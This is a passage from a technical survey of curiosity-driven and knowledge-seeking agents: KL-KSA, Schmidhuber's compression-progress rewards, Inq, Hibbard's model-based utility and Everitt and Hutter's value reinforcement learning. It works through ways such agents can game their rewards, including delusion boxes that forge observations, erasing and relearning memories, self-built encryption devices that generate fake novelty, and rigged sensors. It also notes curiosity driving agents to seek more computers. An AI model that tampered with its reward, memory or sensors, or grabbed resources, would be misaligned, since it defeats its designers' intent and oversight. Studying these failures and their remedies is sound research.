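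Aslanides and colleagues point out that each term of $\xi$ is the product of a weight $w_\nu$, which expresses the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and a probability $\nu(o)$, which expresses the noise within that hypothesis. In a deterministic world $\nu(o)$ is always 0 or 1, so the agent can be unsure of the next observation only if its hypotheses disagree. If hypotheses can contain randomness, the agent can be unsure even when they agree. It might assign an observation a probability of 1/8 because eight equally likely hypotheses each predict a different channel, or because it is sure that the channel is random. The Square and Shannon utilities depend only on the 1/8, so they reward both cases equally.

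### Subtracting the noise

The agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2013, KL-KSA, is rewarded for the change in its weights. If $w_{\nu|o}$ is the weight of $\nu$ after the agent has observed $o$, the information gain it expects from an action is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IG}] = \sum_o \xi(o) \sum_\nu w_{\nu|o} \log \frac{w_{\nu|o}}{w_\nu}.$$

Bayes' rule gives the new weight as $w_{\nu|o} = w_\nu\, \nu(o)/\xi(o)$. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore $\nu(o)/\xi(o)$, and the $\xi(o)$ at the front cancels:

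$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IG}] = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_o \nu(o) \log \frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)} = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \text{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi).$$

The last expression is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, weighted by the agent's weights on the hypotheses before the observation. Each divergence measures how far one hypothesis's prediction is from the agent's average prediction. The action has value only if the hypotheses disagree about its result, because every divergence is zero when they all make the same prediction, however random that prediction is.

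Splitting the logarithm shows how KL-KSA differs from the Shannon agent. With $H$ for entropy,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IG}] = H(\xi) - \sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu).$$

The first term is the Shannon agent's expected utility. The second is the average noise within the hypotheses, which KL-KSA subtracts. The table applies all three utilities to the televisions from the start of the report.

| Situation | Square | Shannon (bits) | KL-KSA (bits) |
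|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a channel that never changes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressing a button known to pick one of eight channels at random | −0.125 | 3 | 0 |
| Pressing a button that is either random or stuck on channel 1, at even odds | −0.34 | 2.22 | 0.72 |
| First press on a set with a fixed but unknown order of eight channels | −0.125 | 3 | 3 |

The Square and Shannon agents each earn the same reward in the second row as in the fourth, whereas KL-KSA earns nothing in one and 3 bits in the other. In the third row, the random hypothesis contains 3 bits of noise and the stuck one contains none, for an average of 1.5 bits. Subtracting this from the 2.22 bits of expected surprise leaves 0.72 bits of information gain. A deterministic world has no noise to subtract, so surprise and information gain were the same for the 2011 agent.

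### A random generator inside the delusion box

Ring and Orseau's box could run only deterministic programs. Suppose it also contains a fair random generator with $n$ possible outputs, and that the agent knows this. Whatever an individual hypothesis claims about the inner environment, it predicts that the generator will produce each output with probability $1/n$. The average prediction is therefore

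$$\xi(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu \cdot \frac1n = \frac1n,$$

and the Shannon agent earns $\log n$ at every step, forever. With 256 outputs this is 8 bits per step, or 8,000 bits in a thousand steps.

For KL-KSA, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by $\nu(o)/\xi(o)$, which equals 1 because both probabilities are $1/n$. The weights don't change, so the agent earns nothing, whichever output appears. If it turned the box off and tried a door that half its hypotheses describe as locked, it would earn 1 bit. The Shannon agent would also earn 1 bit from the door, but it can earn 8 bits by staying with the generator.

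The problem is worse for the Shannon agent if the generator can produce every observation the agent can receive, all with equal probability. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, so no other action could score higher. The agent's best plan is then to turn on the generator at the first step and never turn it off, however much there is to discover outside. The same is true of the Square agent. For this reason, Hibbard's restatement of the claim that a knowledge-seeker may prefer the real environment excludes boxes that can generate all observations with equal probability.

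This calculation applies equally to a generator in a delusion box, a button in the inner environment, and a coin-tossing machine that the agent builds. Known noise is worthless to KL-KSA wherever it comes from. But the agent is indifferent to the box, not averse to it, since it loses nothing by using the box once it has nothing left to learn.

The agent also needs to learn the odds of a random source, and it gains information while it does so. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that the information gained about an action's outcomes falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action. An agent that starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely expects 0.28 bits of information from the first toss. If the coin turns out to be fair, ten thousand tosses yield about 5.6 bits in total, and the next is expected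 to yield less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A Shannon agent would have collected about 10,000 bits from the same tosses.

More complicated noise can hold the agent's interest for much longer. Suppose the coin is replaced by a generator with a million possible outputs, and the agent again starts with every possible set of odds equally likely. It expects to gain about 0.6 bits of information from the first output and still expects about 0.3 bits from the next one after a million outputs, because it has so many separate frequencies to estimate. If it had given substantial initial weight to the simple hypothesis that all outputs are equally likely, it would have lost interest almost at once. KL-KSA is immune only to noise it has already recognised as noise, and how soon it does so depends on its initial weights.

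### A box with no randomness

If the box contains no generator and can run only ordinary programs, what happens depends on how much computing power the agent has. The argument for this, given below, uses standard results about information and is not a published theorem about delusion boxes.

A known function cannot add entropy to its input. Suppose the inner environment is about to show one of eight equally likely channels, which is 3 bits of entropy. A program that swaps the channel numbers around leaves 3 bits. One that shows only whether the number is odd or even leaves 1, and one that always shows a blank screen leaves none. No program can leave more than 3, because each input has only one output, so a program can merge possibilities but not split them.

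The same limit applies to information about the world. *On the Algorithmic Information Between Probabilities* (2023) restates a 1984 lemma by Leonid Levin which says, roughly, that processing a string $x$ with a function $f$ adds little to what it reveals about another string $y$:

$$I(f(x):y) \le I(x:y) + K(f) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $I$ is the information that one string contains about the other, and $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$. Let $x$ be the unaltered observation and $y$ a description of the inner environment. The box can then add at most the information already in its program, which the agent wrote.

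An agent with unlimited computing power therefore gains nothing from a deterministic box, whether it seeks surprise or information. But it has no reason to avoid harmless uses of the box. If it uses the box to swap the channel numbers, for example, it can undo the swap in its own calculations and lose nothing.

However, a limited agent can be surprised even by a pseudorandom generator that it programmed itself. Suppose the generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits of output. For an unlimited agent, the output would contain at most 128 bits of entropy, even if someone else chose the seed. A limited agent that cannot reproduce the calculation will do no better than give each bit a probability of one half, so it will record a million bits of surprise even if it chose the seed. This doesn't violate the rule about entropy, because the agent's reward depends on its own model's probabilities,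 which differ from an ideal reasoner's.

A limited version of KL-KSA would probably resist this particular trick, because it would mistake the rule-based output for noise. If the best hypothesis it can handle is that the output is a series of coin tosses, its weights soon stop changing, and the output then gives it no more reward.

Information gain protects a computationally limited agent from noise more reliably than from its own puzzles, which it may be able to solve by watching but not by calculating. The agent could program the box to imitate the television that reshuffles its eight channels every hour, using a hard-to-compute function to choose each order. Each new order would again be worth 15.3 bits of apparent information. An unlimited agent would earn nothing, because it would already know every order. The limited agent is uncertain only about the result of a calculation it set up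 itself, but if it treats the possible orders as hypotheses about the world, it is rewarded for resolving that uncertainty.

### Traps and untried actions

Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. They define the agent for any countable set of hypotheses, but are most interested in the set of all computable environments, including random ones, with initial weights that favour simple environments.

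A trap is bad for KL-KSA because it ends learning. If a lever drops the agent into a sealed room where nothing ever changes, pulling it might reveal a little about the lever, but the agent would lose everything it could still have learned elsewhere. A prediction-seeking agent might pull the lever on purpose, and so might a Shannon agent if the room contained a television showing static. However, KL-KSA can avoid a trap only if its hypotheses include signs of the danger. If nothing it has seen or initially believed distinguishes the lever from a light switch, it has no reason to be careful.

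The result about untried actions may seem odd, since an agent normally learns what an action does by trying it. Leike and Hutter explain that an ordinary Bayesian agent with these weights learns the value of its own behaviour but generally not the results of actions it never takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case called a dogmatic prior, in which an AIXI agent starts with a strong belief that departing from a certain policy will bring it zero reward forever. The agent therefore never departs from the policy and never learns that the belief is false.

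KL-KSA does better because it seeks out disagreement between its hypotheses. If they disagree substantially about some plan, that plan has a substantial expected information gain, and the agent will follow it or one at least as informative. If the total information available is finite, the expected gain from even the most informative plan must shrink towards zero. The hypotheses that still carry weight must therefore come to agree about every plan within the agent's horizon, including those it has never carried out.

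### What the guarantees assume

These results assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. If it isn't, noise can become rewarding again. Suppose KL-KSA watches a fair coin, but its only hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Since heads and tails are equally common, the odds drift back and forth without settling. An agent that kept watching would repeatedly become almost sure of one false hypothesis and then of the other, and its total information gain would grow without limit. Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair would solve the problem.

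The true hypothesis must have an initial weight above zero, because Bayes' rule can never raise a weight from zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also notes that if the agent plans over an infinite future, its expected information gain may be infinite, which would leave it unable to compare plans. The thesis suggests either discounting the future or using initial weights with finite entropy, which puts a finite limit on what there is to learn.

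AIXI's weights also cause a subtler problem. Programs can stop without printing anything more, which an agent may treat as the world ending, so the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter illustrate the problem with two equally weighted hypotheses and two actions. Action α produces an observation only 10% of the time, which is 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Action β produces a 0 half the time under both hypotheses, so only α can distinguish them. But α's two results have probability 0.05 each and together contribute 0.43 bits to the Shannon agent's formula, while β's single result has probability 0.5 and contributes 0.5 bits. The agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing, because the formula counts the chance that the world will end as if it were knowledge. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the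 problem, making α worth 1 bit and β worth nothing.

The last assumption is unlimited computing power, and Leike and Hutter investigate how closely an ordinary computer could approximate these agents without it. They call a function limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it is as close as desired to the correct one, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. For finite horizons, they prove that both the Shannon agent and KL-KSA have limit-computable policies that come within any chosen margin of the best. For exactly optimal policies, they could prove only a weaker bound, which allows for a machine that can consult an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). They don't expect anyone to improve on that bound. Even limit computability is far from practical, since the program might need to run for longer than the age of the universe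 before its answer was useful.

### Adding rewards back

An agent that only learns is no use for most tasks, so later designs combine KL-KSA with ordinary reward-seeking. The first was BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis. It normally acts to maximise reward, but whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it explores like KL-KSA for a while. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. Its performance, averaged over its lifetime, approaches the best possible. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version with the same guarantee.

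Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, improved on this with an agent they call the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Its performance approaches the best possible at each step, not just on average, with probability 1. Inq considers "expeditions", which are plans of $m$ steps that maximise expected information gain. At each step it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

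$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\, V^{\text{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\text{IG}}$ is the information it expected from the expedition at the outset and $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it acts to maximise reward. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a cap that keeps the probabilities of all the expeditions from adding up to more than 1.

Inq chooses each step of an expedition afresh rather than committing to finish it. For a two-step expedition, the probability of choosing each step is capped at 1/12, so the chance of choosing both is at most 1 in 144. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may look inefficient, but an agent that kept committing to long expeditions would suffer repeated collapses in reward.

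The proof depends on the agent having a finite amount to learn. Inq's initial weights shrink slightly faster with program length than AIXI's, which makes their entropy finite. Inq's expected information gain therefore falls to zero, and its rate of exploration falls with it, so a source of noise cannot keep it exploring indefinitely. The proof also requires that the agent not become more and more farsighted as it ages. No computable agent can achieve this kind of optimality in all computable environments, although Inq itself would be computable if it had only a finite set of hypotheses.

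Inq's asymptotic optimality doesn't protect it from the delusion box, because information gain governs only its exploration. Its reward is an ordinary number, which it can use the box to forge, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker does. If forging earns more reward than the intended task, an agent whose performance approaches the best possible must eventually forge its reward, and Inq's curiosity makes it more likely to discover the box. Asymptotic optimality doesn't protect the agent from traps either. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives zero reward ever after is asymptotically optimal, because nothing it could do from then on would be any better.

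Information gain can also be a poor guide to exploration when the agent has a single fixed task. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* quantifies this problem. After $N$ visits, an agent's possible error about the value of an action shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the information it gains shrinks like $1/N$. After 10,000 visits, the possible error has fallen to a hundredth and the information gain to a ten-thousandth. A bonus based on information gain can therefore vanish while the agent still has good reason to explore. Correct calibration removes this problem, but under a fixed reward the bonus is then no better than one based on counting visits. Information gain has an advantage when the agent's rewards change, because knowledge that was useless for one task may be useful for the next.

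### Beliefs the agent could edit

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the mathematics for a version of AIXI that maximises any continuous utility function of its history instead of a sum of rewards. Such an agent can still delude itself, because its history contains only its actions and perceptions, and a forgery that produces the right history gives it the same utility as the real thing. KL-KSA avoids this problem specifically because a forgery it understands cannot change its beliefs.

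That protection assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its own beliefs. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that it is outside its environment and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. KL-KSA's guarantees depend on the same separation. A physical agent stores its beliefs in memory that its own actions might alter. If its reward program compared the stored beliefs before and after each observation, the agent could learn the order of the eight channels, erase what it had learned and learn it again, gaining 15.3 bits each time. The delusion box does not make this possible, because it changes only what the agent observes, not the record of earlier observations.

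Even if its memory is secure, a knowledge-seeker might want more control over the world than its designer intended. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* argues that universal agents seek power partly as a direct result of their curiosity, not only to secure future reward. KL-KSA has no use for a television full of static, but it might want the laboratory's other computers if they would help it run more experiments.

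## Formal attempts at a reward that self-deception cannot raise

KL-KSA cannot gain reward from noise it models correctly, but it needs unlimited computing power and a set of hypotheses that includes the true one. Jürgen Schmidhuber had started about twenty years earlier with neural networks that a computer could run, and he dealt with noise by rewarding the agent for getting better at prediction.

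### From error to improvement

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) introduced the first version, which rewarded prediction error. One network, the world model, predicted the next observation, and another, the controller, chose the actions and earned reward whenever the prediction was wrong. Boredom was supposed to follow automatically, because the world model's error would fall as it trained on its mistakes, and the controller would then move on. Schmidhuber later called this assumption optimistic in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), because the error on noise never falls.

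The second version appeared the same year. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, added a confidence module, which learns how large the world model's error usually is in each situation $x$. If $c(x)$ is that estimate, the reward is the amount by which it drops when the module trains on the latest result:

$$r_t = c_{\text{before}}(x_t) - c_{\text{after}}(x_t).$$

The estimate can also rise, which makes the reward negative. Suppose the agent watches a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, and the world model always forecasts 0.5, so its error is 0.5 on every toss. If the confidence module starts with an estimate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.5, the agent loses 0.4 in total, and further tosses earn nothing. If the agent instead finds a light that it can learn to predict perfectly, and the estimate starts at 0.5, the agent earns 0.5 in total as the estimate falls to 0. In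 a test world with 100 states, some random and some predictable, the error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

The same paper contains a variant without the confidence module. Another network predicts how training will shift the world model's forecast, and the reward is the absolute size of that predicted shift. The coin moves the forecast up as often as down, so the expected shift is zero and the agent again gets no reward for noise.

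By 2008 Schmidhuber had restated the idea in terms of compression. Let $C(p,h)$ be the number of bits that a compressor $p$ needs to encode the history $h$. The agent's reward is the number of bits saved by improving the compressor:

$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).$$

An agent sitting in the dark can soon compress its history to almost nothing, while one watching white noise cannot compress its history at all. Neither earns further curiosity reward, because neither can improve its compression. This reward differs from a purely statistical measure in how it treats the digits of π, which look random to a learner that counts frequencies. A short program generates all of them, so an agent that found it would save a great many bits.

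### Forgetting and relearning

An agent can also improve by first getting worse. Schmidhuber did not warn about this in either of his two definitions, but a small example shows how it could increase the agent's reward.

Room A always shows 0 and room B always shows 1. The agent's predictor is too simple to tell the rooms apart, so it makes one forecast for both, and after each observation it moves that forecast halfway towards what it saw. If the agent walks back and forth, the forecast settles into a cycle, falling from 2/3 to 1/3 in A and rising back to 2/3 in B. Each visit cuts the error for the current room from 2/3 to 1/3 but raises the error for the other room by the same amount, so the agent never learns anything that lasts.

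The table shows the long-run average reward per visit, and the average per toss when the same predictor observes a fair coin. It assumes that the networks evaluating the predictor can distinguish the rooms.

| Reward | Walking between the rooms | Watching a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Improvement on the latest observation | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Size of the expected shift in the forecast | 0.33 | 0 |
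| Improvement summed over all stored observations | 0.17 | 0 |
| Fall in the estimated error | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the fall in estimated error resists self-deception best because the sum of the rewards telescopes. If the confidence module keeps a separate estimate for each situation, the agent's total reward there equals the first estimate minus the last, ignoring discounting. When the world model forgets, the estimate rises on the next visits, so the agent receives negative reward before it can gain any by relearning. A neural network doesn't keep its estimates fully separate, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

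The row for stored observations is more surprising, because Schmidhuber specifies that the old and new compressors must be tested on the same data, the whole history so far. This stops the simplest form of the trick, but the agent can still gain if new observations arrive before it repairs its model. Suppose a model predicts 100 stored observations perfectly, and the agent corrupts it so that each one takes one bit to encode. The agent loses 100 bits of reward and gets 100 back when it repairs the model. But if ten new observations arrive while the model is corrupted, each also taking one bit, the repair saves 110 bits and the agent gains ten bits overall.

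Bhaskara and Wang derive a formula that explains the profit. They define curiosity reward as the improvement over every transition the agent has visited, and show that without discounting it adds up to

$$\sum_t \bigl[e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{\text{final}})\bigr],$$

where $e_t(\theta_t)$ is the model's error on observation $t$ when it arrived and $e_t(\theta_{\text{final}})$ is the finished model's error on the same observation. An agent can raise this total by knowing more at the end, which is the intention, or by knowing less when each observation arrives. Bhaskara and Wang use the formula for another purpose, to justify a cheaper reward that subtracts an estimate of the unavoidable error from the current error. They do warn that one-step rewards may let a model deteriorate on things it has already learned. Their own reward would also pay again for a learnable event that the model had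 forgotten.

A designer could block the trick by accepting an update only if it lowers the model's total loss on the stored history, and otherwise keeping the old model. In the two rooms, the forecast would then settle at 0 and the reward would stop. But Bhaskara and Wang calculate that re-evaluating the model on its entire history at every step takes time that grows with the square of the number of steps. Schmidhuber left open how to measure progress accurately without frequent re-evaluation.

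Keeping the record free of tampering also matters. Schmidhuber's first rule is to store everything, because the data are "holy", and he estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second. But Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. If the agent could delete old observations, it could do so without losing any reward. Even a perfect record contains only what the agent received, including any observations a delusion box forged.

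### An endless supply of secrets

An agent does not need to forget if it can keep producing new things to learn. Steve Rayhawk suggested a way to do this in 2009, which Looks analyses in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. A pseudorandom generator turns a secret seed of $n$ bits into a sequence of $2^n$ bits, so a 20-bit seed gives about a million bits. The agent sees no pattern in the sequence and has to store all of it. Once it reads the seed, it can replace the sequence with the seed and a short generator program, which shrinks about $2^n$ bits to about $n$. The agent can repeat this with a new seed, and a longer seed earns more reward.

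Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection when Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent builds a device that invents random cryptographic keys, encrypts long runs of 1s and 0s, and then reveals the keys. This is the third act described at the start of the report, building a new source. The same-history rule does not prevent it, because the agent does find a shorter description of data that it actually observed.

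Whether the trick works depends on how the agent measures compression. If only the length of the program counts, an agent with unlimited time gains nothing from the seed. It can write a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the start of the sequence. That program must include about $n$ bits of the sequence to check against, so it is about as long as a program that contains the seed.

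Schmidhuber also proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the time is worth one bit. Looks calculates that the seed is then worth at most about $\log n$ bits, or roughly 4 bits for a 20-bit seed. Writing out the sequence takes about $2^n$ steps even with the seed. Trying every seed against the start of the sequence takes about $n \cdot 2^n$ steps, so searching for the seed is only about $n$ times slower than writing out the sequence with it.

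A real agent is more exposed, because it cannot try every value of a long seed. Given the output of the earlier generator, which expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits, it has to store nearly all of that output until it reads the seed, and then it saves almost a million bits. Compression progress was meant for such limited agents, according to Looks, who suggests weighting the reward by the importance of the data. Progress on pseudorandom strings would then be worth nothing, while progress on books or pictures of faces would still count. This would block the device, but the designer would have to specify in advance what is worth knowing.

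Schmidhuber tried another approach in 1997. Two opposing modules, each made of programs that could modify themselves, proposed experiments and bet on the results. When they disagreed, the system ran the experiment and transferred reward from the loser to the winner. These transfers left the total reward unchanged, however many secrets were available. A module that kept losing bets on encrypted sequences could also learn to refuse them. Each module would still be rewarded for finding secrets that the other had not learned to avoid.

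An agent with a delusion box wouldn't have to build the device. It could program the box to display the sequence and later the seed, just as a limited version of KL-KSA could use the box to set itself puzzles whose answers are too hard to calculate in advance.

### When making novelty is the purpose

Schmidhuber would not call all self-generated surprise cheating. *Driven by Compression Progress* defines curiosity as the desire "to create or discover" data with regularities the observer does not yet know. On this theory, a composer earns intrinsic reward by making a tune whose pattern a listener can learn, but not immediately. A song heard ten times in a row becomes too predictable, and one in a completely unfamiliar style may seem like noise. A comedian combines familiar ideas so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts did separately. Physicists design experiments that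 produce data governed by laws they don't yet know.

Schmidhuber recalls grinning involuntarily at each improvement while learning to juggle three balls. He also describes two of his drawings, one of a face and one of a butterfly with a vase of flowers, based on simple geometric rules that he found after hundreds of failed attempts. In both cases he produced the novelty he enjoyed. Treating all self-made novelty as a fault would prevent a curious agent from ever composing music or running an experiment.

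Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a design for a system that improves itself indefinitely by alternating between learning from its data and generating novel data or tasks to learn from, with no human to filter them. Training on everything it generates would not work, because language models trained naively on their own output tend to deteriorate, a failure known as model collapse. The system therefore has to predict which of the data and tasks it generates will be worth the effort of learning.

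They study how well past progress predicts further progress. They measure a stall by the number of bits of complexity the agent has added to its model since the last breakthrough. For two broad ways of assigning probabilities to data, each extra bit roughly halves the chance of another breakthrough, so ten bits reduce it about a thousandfold. A third way, which penalises long computations, leaves almost no chance of further progress. They conclude that, other things being equal, the best object to study is the one that yielded progress most recently. This would be poor advice for an agent that owned Yudkowsky's device, which reveals a key every minute and so would always have produced a recent breakthrough.

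Herrmann and Schmidhuber anticipate the objection that they ignore the content of what the agent learns. They reply that considering content means choosing better prior probabilities, and that a mature system would learn which families of objects tend to be worth studying. But an agent that judged by saved bits would learn that encrypted sequences are very reliably worth studying. Experience can correct a wrong prediction of the reward, but it can't fix this problem, because the agent predicts the reward correctly and the reward itself is flawed.

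A better test is whether what an agent learns from a source of novelty it has built also applies to the rest of the world. Building the source is the intended behaviour if it does and a failure if it doesn't. This test follows from the reason for wanting compression in the first place. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past helps an agent predict the future and solve tasks that others set it, and he explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm. The assumption is sound for the physicist's experiment. Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of falling objects that people had observed long before, and it also applies to apples that have not fallen yet. The key to one encrypted sequence, however, explains only that sequence.

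Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish an object that is compressible by itself from one that helps compress what the agent already knew. A designer could turn this distinction into a rule by rewarding only compression savings on observations that the agent did not produce. The device would then bring no reward, but a tune would also bring none unless it taught the agent something about other music. The agent would have to track which observations it had produced, too, and this gets harder the more it changes its surroundings.

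### Hibbard's utility from a model of the world

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker deceives itself because its utility depends on what it observes. In 2012, Hibbard proposed making utility depend instead on what the agent believes is happening in the world. For example, when his pet dogs are out of sight, he is content because he believes, based on a mental model, that they are resting in the kitchen. A film on television changes what he sees but not this model, because he knows it is a film.

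The agent computes its utility in two steps. It first picks the single most probable program that explains its history,

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $\rho(q)$ favours short programs. Unlike those in Ring and Orseau's model, these programs may contain randomness. Then it considers the possible histories $z$ of the program's internal states, which stand for the parts of the world it cannot see, and averages a utility over them:

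$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_\lambda(h, z).$$

Hibbard works through an example with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent can observe $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, $v$ takes the previous value of $r$, and $s$ follows a fixed rule based on the previous $r$ and $v$, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it outputs the current value of $r$. It also has a delusion box, an action that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses.

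Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box once it has learned the right model. While it observes $s$, it knows the next value of $r$. If it blinds itself, it has to rely on the rule, and the 1% errors accumulate until it can only guess. The forged observations cannot help, because the model already represents them as forged.

Hibbard proves this for only one example, though he expects the same reasoning to hold more widely because an agent generally needs accurate observations to estimate the state of the world. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has built its model, and the description must later match something in that model. The goal "John Smith is healthy" is useless if the agent never works out who John Smith is. If the world contained no randomness, an agent with a perfect model would have no further need to observe it, so it would lose nothing by using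 the delusion box.

The model must also be accurate. Hibbard accepts this condition in a 2013 note, arguing that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, whatever its goals are.

### Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning

Hibbard's approach requires the designer to write down the utility function, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter have the agent learn the utility function from rewards, which it treats as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself.

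A person or program with the true utility function $u^*$ observes the state $s$ and sends out an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives

$$r = d_s(\check r),$$

where $d_s$ is the self-delusion function, which belongs to the state. If nobody has tampered with anything, it passes the reward through unchanged.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, including any effect of tampering. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and it implies a second forecast, $C(r \mid s)$, of the reward an honest signal would bring. The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state that could result:

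$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for all } r.$$

In the chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns a 2/3 chance to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 chance to losing being worth +1, while the neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. It treats the forged 1 as proof that losing is worth +1, so it values the plan at 1. The constraint forbids this plan because the agent is certain that it will receive a 1 but gives an unrigged sensor only a 1/3 chance of reporting 1 after a loss. Losing without rigging the sensor has an expected value of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

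The general result is that the agent values a permitted action by its expected utility under each candidate function, weighted by how likely that function is to be the true one:

$$V(a) = \sum_{u} C(u) \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s).$$

The agent's objective no longer includes the received reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by forging it. The proof shows that a permitted action cannot shift the agent's beliefs about $u^*$ in a direction the agent can predict. Everitt and Hutter adapted this principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. In their analogy, deciding to open the fridge should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

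The constrained agent was also tested in a toy model with five inner states and four kinds of delusion. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose the delusion that reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only undeluded states.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that at least one permitted action exists and that the two forecasts agree whenever the signal is accurate. Everitt and Hutter show how to construct $C$ from a few states that the designer knows are free of delusion, but they leave open how well this works when the match is only approximate. The constraint also permits some delusions that the agent has no incentive to choose, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in a state where every candidate utility is 0.

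### Can either remedy protect curiosity?

Hibbard's example is close to curiosity. The agent earns its reward by knowing the value of a hidden variable, and it refuses the delusion box because the box would make it ignorant of that value. A designer could reward an agent in the same way for knowing which channel a television in the next room is showing. But the designer has to name the variable beforehand, whereas curiosity is supposed to lead the agent to things the designer hasn't thought of. The agent also earns as much for knowing something easy as for learning something difficult. If it could reach the television, it might jam the set on one channel to make the answer easy to know. The agent in Hibbard's example can't do this, because its actions don't affect the hidden variables.

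Rewarding the agent for reducing its uncertainty about hidden variables fails in another way. If the television changes channel at random, its current channel is a new hidden fact each time, and each look removes 3 bits of uncertainty, so the agent is again rewarded for watching noise. KL-KSA avoids this by rewarding only information about which hypothesis is true, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable program and has no other hypotheses to compare it with. It would have to keep them all, which would make its design close to KL-KSA.

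Everitt and Hutter's constraint transfers more easily. One could allow only actions after which the agent expects to see what the inner environment would have shown it, with the same probabilities. A surprise-seeker in a quiet room could not then use a delusion box to fill its view with static, because it would expect an unaltered camera to show a quiet room. To apply the rule, the agent would have to forecast the unaltered view, which would require some observations that the designer knew to be genuine. The rule would stop the agent only from altering its own observations. If the room contained a button that switched on a real television, or the parts to build one, the agent could still watch static, because an unaltered camera would show it too.

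Both remedies direct the agent towards the state of the world rather than the evidence it receives. But a curious agent's reward concerns its own beliefs, which are also part of the world. If a designer defines a good state as one in which the agent has just learned something, an agent that erases and relearns the television's channel order really does bring about that state. Its sensors are accurate and its model of what happened is correct, so neither remedy rules this out.

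To stop an agent from changing the people whose values it serves, Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* has it judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. It might help to treat knowledge similarly, by comparing the agent's present beliefs with the best it has ever had and rewarding only improvements on that record. The agent would then earn nothing by relearning what it had forgotten, provided it could not alter the stored record. But it could still set a new record with each key that Yudkowsky's device revealed.

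## Simulations of the idealised agents

AIXI and the knowledge-seeking agents need unlimited computing power, but rough versions of them can run in a web browser if their simulated world is small enough. Aslanides presented software for this in a master's thesis, *AIXIJS* (2016), and published experiments with it with colleagues the following year. As far as they knew, nobody had compared these agents experimentally before.

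### The maze and its dispenser

The agents' world is a maze on a grid of 10 × 10 tiles. An agent starts in the top left corner and can move one tile in any of four directions or stand still. At each step it observes only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, and it receives a reward of −1 for an ordinary move or −10 for bumping into a wall. A tile called the dispenser gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent is on it. Apart from these rewards, the dispenser is indistinguishable from an empty tile.

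The knowledge-seeking agents don't try to earn this reward, but they do observe it. The dispenser works like a biased coin that they toss by standing on it. It is the only random thing in the maze, and each toss gives 0.81 bits of surprise on average, even after the agent knows the odds.

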